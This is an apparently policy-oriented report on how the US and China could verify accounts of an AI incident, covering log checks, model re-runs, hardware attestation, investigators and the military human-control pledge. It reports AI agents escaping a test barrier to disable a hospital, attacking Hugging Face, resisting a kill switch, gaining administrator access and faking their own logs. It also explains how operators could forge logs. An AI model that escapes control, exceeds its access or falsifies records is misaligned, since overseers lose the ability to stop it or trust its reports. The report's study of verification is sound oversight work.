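Investigators could instead re-run the model to test whether it produced the commands in the log. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually choose each token partly at random. A number called the seed determines the random choices, so a checker with the right seed can repeat them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this to test a claimed output:

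1. The operator supplies the exact model, its settings, the input, the claimed output and the seed.
2. The checker feeds the input and output through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. This can be three to five times faster than writing the output again.
3. At each position, the checker works out which token the model would have chosen and compares it with the token in the log.
4. The checker combines the differences over many tokens and compares the result with those from honest runs.

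The model gives each possible token i a score ℓ_i, and the seed adds some random noise g_i. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the noise counts. The model chooses the token with the highest total, ℓ_i + T × g_i. If the checker's choice is v and the claimed token is c, the difference between them is:

δ = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_c + T × g_c)

If both are the same token, δ is zero. A dishonest log would tend to produce many large differences.

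In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. From 300 tokens, the test could detect almost perfectly whether an operator had substituted a more compressed version of the model. The experiments included fairly small open-weight models. Subtle changes were harder to detect when the operator and the checker used different types of chip.

Researchers disagree about whether re-running a model can reproduce its output exactly. Chips round numbers during a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result and eventually the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different outputs, even with random choice switched off. *IMMACULATE* (2026) calls exact reproduction infeasible for this reason and accepts small deviations. Baker and colleagues think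 fairly simple changes could remove all six obstacles they identify to exact reproduction. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) treats output as exactly repeatable if the seed, software and type of chip stay the same. A checker could then re-run only selected parts.

An operator can make an AI system's output repeatable by controlling the whole set-up in advance, but companies that serve many customers on mixed hardware usually don't. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has published software for repeatable output, apparently with little loss of speed. A company that wanted foreign investigators to believe its logs could adopt similar software before an incident.

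Some tests use less computation by comparing fingerprints of the model's internal calculations instead of repeating its random choices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that such a fingerprint shows only that a text is consistent with the model. An operator could write a harmless log by hand, run it through the model and obtain a valid fingerprint.

Re-running should also work for agents, but the checker would need far more than the original instructions. Each step an agent takes depends on what the previous step returned, so the record would have to include the hospital's login pages, error messages and any files the agent opened. The checker could then replay each decision without contacting the hospital again. Some of those files might contain Chinese patients' data, which Beijing would not want on an American company's servers or in a shared investigation.

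A convincing re-run could still support a false account. After the incident, a company could give the same model a harmless task, save the session and present it as the log of the incident. The model would have written every word of that log. Hashes sent before the incident would expose the substitution, because the new session would not match them.

The model's owner will also want to keep the model secret. Baker and colleagues suggest a small, jointly secured computing facility, where the verifier controls the machines and the owner controls what information leaves the building. They say such facilities still need to be built. *IMMACULATE* instead has the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the model, similar to a hash, and the server later prove that an audited answer came from a close enough version of that model.

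Zero-knowledge proofs would offer stronger assurance because they can prove, without revealing a model, that it produced an answer. They are far too slow for an emergency. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a small model. Another would need roughly 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer. Ansari thinks the technology needs about five to ten more years of research.

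An open-weight model avoids the secrecy problem because Beijing could run its own copy. A match would show which model was used but not which of its many users had run it.

Hardware attestation provides evidence from the chip itself:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is an approved version.
2. It computes a hash of the model and the program it is about to run.
3. It signs a statement containing these hashes with a secret key stored in the hardware.
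4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the declared model and program.

A more advanced version would sign a certificate for every output, linking it to the model and input that produced it. This would also suit interactions between AI systems, because a certificate could link a specific command to a specific model. Ansari expects the basic version to be available for ordinary use of models in two to three years, and certificates for each output in five to ten. Nvidia already sells chips with suitable security features, but none of the four large providers in the study offers such proof with its models' ordinary answers.

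The UK's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests on secure hardware in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology. The pilot is a useful precedent for letting outsiders test a model without taking a copy, but the parties were cooperating. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and Baker and colleagues doubt that those in current AI chips are robust. A rival might also refuse to trust the chip's manufacturer.

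### For whom it acted

Investigators who know which model was involved still need to find out who was responsible for it. If the agent ran through a company's service, they could trace the request to an account, then to a payment and perhaps to a person. Ansari finds that all four large providers already link requests to customer accounts and keep some form of log. This finding applies directly to interactions between AI systems, though the providers don't check every customer's identity as a bank would.

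Records can contain false names, as with the fraudulent accounts that Moonshot allegedly used to access Claude. Even accurate records of an agent running on rented servers might lead only to a middleman.

The evidence is much weaker on whether a government was behind the company. For example, China called the American claim that Beijing probably knew about the distillation campaigns "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Server logs could show whether Chinese companies sent the requests, but not what an official in Beijing knew. Showing that would require a written message to the official or a recorded conversation.

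Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties as indirect evidence. A government can usually detect a violation on its territory sooner than a foreign verifier can, so its failure to report one may be a sign that it is complicit. The same reasoning could apply to a cloud company and its customers.

Inferring government approval from silence is risky in the first days of an incident. OpenAI's early silence about the Hugging Face attack did not indicate that Washington had approved it, because the company did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Silence becomes more suspicious once a company has filed a report with its government. But Beijing would then need to know when Washington received the report, which again depends on trusting American records.

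### Whether it was an accident

No technical method can prove intent. Suppose an American agency wanted to disrupt the hospital and arranged for a company to run a genuine hacking test behind a deliberately weak barrier. The agent escapes and shuts down the hospital. The log is complete, the hashes match and a re-run reproduces every command, but a company that had built a weak barrier by mistake could have the same evidence.

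Many models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they act, and an investigator might see from these records that an agent was trying to pass a test. Ansari notes that these steps do not always reflect how the model reached its decision. Anthropic can return the full reasoning to a customer who asks for it, while OpenAI provides only summaries. Even a faithful record would show what the agent's task was, but not why someone gave it that task or left the barrier weak.

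Documents written before the incident are better evidence of what people meant to do. They include the test plan, the agent's instructions, the rules for its network access and any warnings from staff. A company could send a hash of its test plan to an outside body before each test of an agent's hacking skills, then disclose the plan if something went wrong. The hash would show that the company had not written the plan afterwards, but it could not rule out a secret verbal order.

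Only people could reveal such an order. Baker and colleagues describe a way for staff to speak privately to a foreign verifier, which investigators could adapt to an incident:

1. The company lists the employees who worked on the project. The verifier looks for missing people by comparing the list with publications and other public information.
2. All of them visit an office that the verifier has secured. Each visit lasts equally long, so the company can't identify a whistleblower by the time spent there.
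3. Each employee reads the parts of the official account that concern their own work, on a computer that both sides supervise.
4. The employee answers questions that the two sides have agreed in advance and can report anything false. The agreed limits protect trade secrets.
5. The verifier looks for contradictions between the answers and the records. A reward could depend on finding independent evidence for an employee's report, which would discourage inventions.

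Interviews may expose a violation that no whistleblower has chosen to reveal, if people who agreed on a story contradict each other. Better lie detectors could help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Both methods need little new technology, and they work best when many people know the truth. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But a single test might involve only a handful of engineers, and a secret order could involve only two people. AI systems are also taking over more engineering work, which leaves fewer human witnesses.

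The evidence can disprove a claim of accident more easily than it can confirm one. A written instruction to attack the hospital would disprove the claim, but the absence of one could mean either that nobody gave the instruction or that someone gave it over the phone. Beijing would have to judge how likely each explanation was from the agent's actions, the company's records and how quickly Washington had asked for the damage to be stopped. The same limit applies when a government says a military drone malfunctioned.

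### Whether it has stopped

To stop the agent, the developer would end its process, cancel its passwords and ask the rental company to wipe the two servers. Ansari reports that some large providers can already suspend a running deployment. But a stop command may not work, as OpenAI found when its kill switch failed in September.

An inspector could confirm that the known servers were off. If the servers had suitable chips, remote attestation could show that they had restarted with different software. Neither check would find a copy of the AI system on a server that nobody knew about.

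How a government's account could be checked depends largely on where the model runs. An agent consists of a model and the software that connects it to tools, and the two can run on different computers. If the software is on a rented server but relies on a model at the developer's data centre for every decision, the developer can block its requests. This would stop all copies of the agent at once, unless they could switch to another model. Records from a network tap could then help to show that the developer had stopped answering the requests.

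Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use, because the verifier has to know about all of them. They see more promise in using strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely. This would suit a secret American or Chinese model whose owner had protected it well. It can't work for an open-weight model, since anyone could already have a copy.

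Beijing could also watch the hospital's network. Suppose an active agent had a 20 per cent chance of being discovered on any given day. Its chance of staying hidden for ten days would be 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so ten quiet days would be fairly reassuring. But if the agent was waiting for a later date, its daily chance of discovery could be close to zero, and Beijing would learn very little from even a quiet month.

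## The pledge to keep humans in military decisions

After an incident, investigators may never establish whether a person ordered an AI system's actions. Trump and Xi have reportedly promised that a person will always be involved in the use of military AI. The main source is an interview Treasury Secretary Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the leaders met in Shenzhen.

### What Bessent said and what Beijing published

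Bessent described the pledge in three ways, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers any military decision SI makes, while the other two cover only major actions or operations. He did not explain what makes an action major.

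No joint text is known. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Frudd writes that the White House did not reply to The Epoch Times's request for more information before publication.

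The Chinese readout is more general. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report carried by Global Times. He did not mention military decisions in that passage. China's embassy in Washington repeated the phrase the same day, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. Beijing does not appear to have confirmed or denied Bessent's version. Bessent was in Shenzhen and leads the AI talks with China, so he was well placed to know, but he was also presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements.

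An earlier statement is narrower but better documented. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published this wording and the Chinese government repeated it in its summary, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. They also called for prudent and responsible development of military AI. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says the United States had worked towards the statement for a couple of years. He considers it a win that both governments' readouts included the same sentence, but says, "I wouldn't call it an agreement".

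China had a reason to hesitate, because the United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments in 2022. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) suggests that the United States might have seemed to be coaxing China into a promise that required nothing new of the Americans.

All of these formulas would forbid an AI system from launching a nuclear missile by itself. The table applies them to two conventional cases, and the results are inferences from the wording.

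| Formula | A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile without waiting for approval | A commander starts a large drone attack, and the drones then choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent: humans involved in "any military decisions" | Forbidden, if read literally | Forbidden, if read literally |
| Bessent: no autonomy for "major military actions" | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
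| Bessent: no "major military operation" launched without a human | Allowed | Allowed, because a human launched it |
| Xi: AI under human control | Allowed if the crew can stop the gun | Unclear, and may depend on whether the commander can call the drones back |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered |

### Approval, supervision and limits set in advance

When an armed drone boat is on patrol, an officer might have to approve each shot, or might watch the boat choose its targets and step in to stop it if necessary. Or a commander might decide beforehand where the boat may go, what it may attack and for how long, then leave it to act. Military writers often call the first arrangement "in the loop" and the second "on the loop". Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that most proposals rely on vague calls for human control, and PRIO reports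 that she wants a clear classification of the purposes and types of human involvement.

| Role of the human | Published US policy | Published Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Required for nuclear use, but not for conventional weapons in general | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, with no similar rule for conventional ones |
| Watches and can stop the system | Allowed, with lighter review for some defences of ships and bases | The main public standard for weapons |
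| Sets limits beforehand | Allowed after senior officials have reviewed the weapon | Not clearly forbidden, unless nobody could stop the weapon |

The Biden administration promised in its 2022 nuclear weapons policy, quoted by ChinaTalk, to keep a person involved in every critical step of informing and carrying out a president's decision. This promise goes further than the 2024 statement because it also covers the information on which a president acts. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, but laws can change or be ignored.

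The main American rule on conventional weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require someone to approve each shot. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself generally needs senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised defences against sudden missile attacks. It doesn't cover cyber capabilities, so a military AI agent that disabled a Chinese radar network would fall outside it, though arguably within Bessent's pledge.

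The rule may be changing. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, which ended around the start of September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI, but Congress had not passed either when Frudd wrote in November.

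China's armed forces have published no rule as detailed as the American directive. In a 2021 position paper, the government said weapons must stay under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. A 2022 Chinese paper for UN talks described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human involvement throughout their use, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the definition leaves the PLA a lot of room to develop autonomous weapons.

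At those talks the United States has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". American representatives said in March 2025 and March 2026 that existing law does not require such standards and that the standards could restrict legitimate weapons, according to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue have begun to define the phrase, while their American counterparts leave it out of their terminology. The United States still publishes more detailed rules than China, which publishes few.

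Americans who write about military AI also disagree with each other. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, think that approval of each strike comes far too late to keep humans in charge. They would build the commander's intent and limits into the system so that these apply continuously. Depending on how Bessent's pledge is read, this would count either as human involvement or as the autonomy he said the leaders had ruled out.

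### Why an outsider cannot see the difference

A satellite can photograph a drone boat but not the settings that determine whether it waits for permission to fire. Two boats that look identical could follow different procedures. Brookings (2020) found Chinese progress in this field difficult to evaluate and could only look for signs of weapons that "may possess a range of levels of autonomy".

The settings can also change quickly. Crews can already set some shipboard guns to fire automatically or only on an order. A similar weakness affected the two governments' agreement in June 1998, when Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin promised to stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check whether the other had complied, and crews could reload the old targets within minutes.

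Even a genuine record of human approval is weak evidence of human judgement. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on a target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the account. The Diplomat accepts that operators approved the strikes but doubts that they kept full control. In March 2003, the crew of an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the crew decided to fire without correcting the error.

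A person who decides freely may also be relying on a machine's report. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear policy, told ChinaTalk that AI has to be used throughout the American nuclear command system, including early warning, while the president keeps the decision to launch. A president could launch because of a false alarm from such a system without breaking the 2024 statement. NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* raises the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough.

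### What partial checks could catch

The two armed forces could start by exchanging doctrine, with each telling the other which actions need approval, who may give it and what "major" means. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University and Melanie Sisson give a Chinese and an American view of possible rules. Jiang wants a shared definition of meaningful human control so that the two countries can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by September, when The Straits Times described them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

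American and Chinese experts in the same unofficial dialogue have made a small start on definitions by writing parallel lists of AI terms, published as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. But a state that wanted to cheat could hand over an honest-looking manual and train its crews from another. Exchanging manuals would mostly help two governments that mean to keep the pledge but understand it differently. It would also give each side a specific promise to cite if a defector or an intercepted order later revealed that the other's real procedure was different.

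A demonstration would be harder to fake than a manual, though not by much. American officers might watch a Chinese drone boat find a target, stop and wait for permission. The PLA could install the waiting mode for the day and remove it afterwards. Suppose the Americans begin with 50 per cent confidence that China keeps the pledge. An honest force always passes, and a cheating one passes 90 per cent of the time. After a pass, their confidence should be:

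0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53 per cent

Choosing the boat at random and at short notice would make the test more informative, but the test still couldn't show what software the boat would run in a war.

Sealed logs could reveal more. Each weapon would record its mode, its software version, what it recommended, what the operator saw and when the operator approved. The armed forces would use hashes to commit to the logs in advance, as a company could, and open the relevant part only after an incident. If an operator approved a complex attack in two seconds, investigators could reasonably conclude that the operator had exercised little judgment. But the armed forces could cheat by programming a pause before each recorded approval, or by giving the real orders through a system that keeps no log.

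A government that had broken the pledge could also refuse to open the logs. An honest government might refuse too, because the logs would show what its sensors can detect, and American law limits what the Pentagon may reveal to the PLA. The hashes pose a smaller problem. If a weapon sent one to the rival each time it made a decision, a sudden burst would show that forces had become active. Sending them at fixed intervals would hide this.

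Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft rely much less on the other side's honesty, because each force could record violations with its own sensors. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The US and China also have rules from 2014 for encounters between their ships and aircraft, but these were written mainly for crewed craft. New rules could set a minimum distance, require a signal that marks a craft as uncrewed, and ban it from aiming weapons radar at the other side.

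A state that broke these rules would have to do so in view of its rival. It could blame a malfunction once or twice, but repeated violations would be hard to explain. Compliance would not show whether anyone on shore was watching the craft, since a fully autonomous boat could obey every rule. That may not matter much for preventing collisions and accidental shots. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) similarly argues for regulating AI weapons by how they behave. But cyberattacks have no equivalent of a minimum distance, so Sisson's rule would be much harder to check.

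### Is a pledge that nobody can check worth having?

Leaders in both countries have reasons to keep much of this pledge. Xi has spent years strengthening the Party's control over the PLA and would gain nothing from a machine that could start a war without him. An American president has the same interest in keeping control over that decision. Officers and officials who object to a risky system can also cite the pledge.

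Unverified promises have sometimes worked when both sides wanted the result. In autumn 1991, President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Both countries withdrew thousands, though American officials later said Russia had not done everything it promised.

There may also be time to add detail to the pledge. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that AI changes quickly but armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. It also notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing it. This easier part of the Shenzhen pledge could therefore still become a written commitment.

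Governments have less self-interest in keeping the pledge when fighting is fast. An anti-ship missile that appears 25 kilometres away, travelling at 850 metres a second, leaves about 29 seconds to respond. An officer who takes 10 seconds to approve each shot uses about a third of that time per shot. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. CNAS (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, notes that Chinese and American scholars both foresee combat that could become too fast for human control. A government is most likely to break the pledge in these conditions, and its rival would find a breach especially hard to detect.

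Vague wording would make a breach easy to deny. In September 2015, Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018, American officials were reporting Chinese missiles there. Beijing described its installations as necessary defences. A government accused of breaking the pledge could similarly argue that its action did not count as a "major" military action.

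The pledge could also make accidents more dangerous. If Beijing believes that American forces never take major action without a human, it has more reason to treat a strike by a malfunctioning American drone as deliberate. Washington might also hesitate to admit the malfunction, because doing so could sound like admitting that it had broken the pledge. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that a prompt warning about a malfunction is not an admission of a breach, and by sending it through the incident channel or a military line.

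## Who could do the checking, and why each side may refuse

If the US government says that a runaway test shut down the hospital in Guangzhou, the Chinese government will ask who has examined the American company's records. Neither country's officials have a right to see the records of the other's AI developers. Whoever does the checking will need permission from the people whose account is in doubt, or will have to spy on them.

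### Companies and intelligence services

The company running an AI system has the best access to the evidence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reconstructs what the agents did in July, and OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the main findings. The headline of Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still promised a list of what OpenAI had not disclosed.

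A developer also has the strongest reasons to present events favourably. An American company could face lawsuits, and a Chinese one might have to admit breaking data law, as Moonshot allegedly did. Beijing would treat a company's report as coming from an interested party.

Intelligence services can look inside a company's systems without permission. In March 2014, newspapers published leaked documents showing that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Washington could use similar access to a Chinese AI laboratory to check whether the laboratory's account of an incident was true.

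But an intelligence service can rarely show such evidence without revealing its sources or methods, and other countries have reason to be sceptical. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council intercepts and satellite photographs as proof of Iraqi weapons programmes. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Neither the US nor China would accept the other's intelligence services as verifiers, but intelligence can reassure a government's own leaders that a rival is telling the truth, which may be enough to calm a crisis.

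### National testing institutes

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, sees unreleased American models because developers volunteer them. It can test Chinese open-weight models without asking anyone. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, against almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models last year, compared with one from British developers. Lee and Hedlin add that China's internet regulator has recently required safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control.

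The exchange on testing that Bessent expects would help each side understand the other's results, but it wouldn't be enough for an incident inquiry. Beijing would want to know what a particular agent did during the incident, and tests only show what a model can do. CAISI is also part of the US government, so it would be checking its own government's account.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The closest precedent for an outside inquiry is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The last column of the table is an inference about what those terms would have meant if the victim had been Chinese.

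| Question | At OpenAI | If Beijing had been waiting for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who let them in? | OpenAI, under an agreement reached on 29 July | A company could have refused |
| What could they study? | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July | Other targets that agents may have attacked through the same message board were out of scope |
| What did they see? | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million message-board entries | Probably more than any foreign official would get |
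| Whom did they question? | Nine OpenAI researchers, in some depth | Nobody from the US government |
| What was closed to them? | OpenAI's internal systems, and the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated | Nobody could re-run the model |
| Who controlled publication? | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Beijing would have to trust METR about what was missing |

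OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and handed over a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for contact with the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

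A rival government would want exactly this sort of test for completeness. It was possible because OpenAI kept agreeing to new requests.

METR thinks serious tampering with the records is unlikely but cannot rule it out. The agents had experimented with faking their own logs, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small and easy to spot. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system behind the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents.

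There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. A Chinese reviewer could fairly object that an American model had helped investigate its own part in the attack.

METR charged no fee, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. METR also says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions while drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

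METR's report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI removed anything important to the conclusions. A similar statement would suit the US and China well, because an inspector who is not allowed to publish a secret could still tell the other government whether it affects the conclusions.

METR is American, so Beijing might ask for a Chinese expert on the team. Private scientists have worked with a rival country before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, while the two governments were still arguing about whether anyone could verify a ban on testing.

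### Britain, Singapore and other third countries

The UK's AI Security Institute has more experience inside American companies than any other foreign body. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies gave it access voluntarily. But Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, so Beijing would hardly regard the institute as neutral.

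Singapore has good relations with both countries. In April 2025 it hosted a conference where researchers from American and Chinese institutions helped draw up shared priorities for AI safety research. But it has no known record of investigating an incident inside an American or Chinese laboratory. Washington also has doubts about Singapore, which the chip rule of 16 November 2026 lists among five countries with a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert advanced chips to unauthorised destinations.

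### A joint team

American and Chinese investigators worked together after a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in southern China on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people aboard. Under international aviation rules, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the country that built the plane may take part. American investigators travelled to China, and a laboratory in Washington helped recover data from the flight recorders.

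That May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials thought someone in the cockpit had deliberately put the plane into a dive. Two years after the crash, China's regulator had still not announced a cause. The technical work had gone ahead, but the two sides never published a shared account.

Under the aviation rule, China would lead the inquiry into the Guangzhou hospital case, and the United States would lead if a Chinese agent harmed an American hospital. This is fair, but most of an agent's records would be on the developer's servers abroad, whereas a crashed plane lies in the country that leads the inquiry.

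Joint teams are also vulnerable to accusations unrelated to their work. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories cooperated on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The programme ended after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

### An international body

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual model. It inspects nuclear sites around the world and can act on intelligence from governments, but its powers depend on the host country. When it demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

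China's experience hosting international investigators is less encouraging. In early 2021, a World Health Organization international team visited Wuhan to study the origin of COVID-19 with Chinese scientists. The organisation's head later said the team had difficulty getting raw data.

No comparable body exists for AI. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. The current US administration would probably not let the organisation inspect American companies, given Kratsios's objection to global governance.

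### A draft treaty with two verifiers

In November 2025, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a draft treaty meant to require less trust. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and putting large groups of AI chips under supervision. It uses "superintelligence" in the usual sense, not the Trump administration's.

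A shared technical body would coordinate the inspections, under a council whose first members would be the United States and China. Each country would also do its own verification through its intelligence services. The shared body would have to give both governments everything it received, unfiltered, so each could study the same material and reach its own conclusions.

If one government suspected a hidden site in the other country, the draft provides for these steps:

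1. The government asks for a "challenge inspection" and presents credible information.
2. The council decides by consensus whether to approve it.
3. The host has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave.
4. Inspectors whom both sides have approved examine the site.
5. They report to the council only what bears on the treaty.

A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, a challenge inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no state is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

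The draft borrows other practices from arms control. The last column applies them to an AI incident.

| Practice | Earlier use | In the draft | After an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference with national technical means (satellites and other ways of observing from a distance) | The 1972 treaty on anti-missile systems | No interference and no deliberate concealment | Satellites cannot see an agent's logs |
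| Inspectors on site | Hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty | US and Chinese inspectors approve larger training runs in person | Could copy or read logs at the company |
| Watching the gates | 13 years at former missile factories, without going inside | Cameras and sensors at data centres | Resembles a network tap on traffic leaving the building |
| Sharing technical data | START parties exchanged data from missile tests | Companies declare their training code and data | Sealed logs, opened on request |
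| Protecting secrets | Nuclear inspectors owe confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks | Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from training sites | Reading rooms like the one METR used |

The promise of non-interference is hard to transfer to AI. A government keeps the 1972 promise by not blinding the other side's satellites. Scher and colleagues include cyber and signals capabilities in national technical means, and a similar promise about those might require Beijing to leave American hackers alone inside a Chinese network, which no security service would agree to. The draft limits the promise to methods consistent with international law, but governments disagree about whether spying through computers is lawful.

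The ban on concealment is more useful. After an incident, neither government would let a company delete or falsify the relevant logs.

The draft treaty is mainly meant to stop dangerous training. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. Their treaty would leave groups of up to 16 leading chips unmonitored, which could be enough to run an agent like the one in Guangzhou. They also say the political will for their treaty does not exist. But the two verifiers don't depend on the rest of the treaty. A much smaller agreement could give American and Chinese experts the same incident file and let each team write its own report.

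### Secrets, hardware and law

An inspector who reads an agent's log may learn which software flaw it used, how it got around its developer's safeguards and how the hospital's network is laid out. Either government could use that knowledge in an attack. The best protection is to repair the flaws before the inspection, while the company preserves the log, and to let inspectors read it on the company's premises without taking copies. This would work for many commercial accidents but not for a military system, because its sensors and tactics cannot be patched in a week. Even the draft treaty allows lighter physical inspection of the most sensitive sites.

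Each side distrusts the other's chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, and asked it to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and no public evidence has shown otherwise. But the fear of tracking has some basis, since ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes Senate proposals to have the Commerce Department track AI chips. Chinese officials would therefore hesitate to accept a signed statement from an American chip, just as American officials would hesitate to accept one from a Huawei chip.

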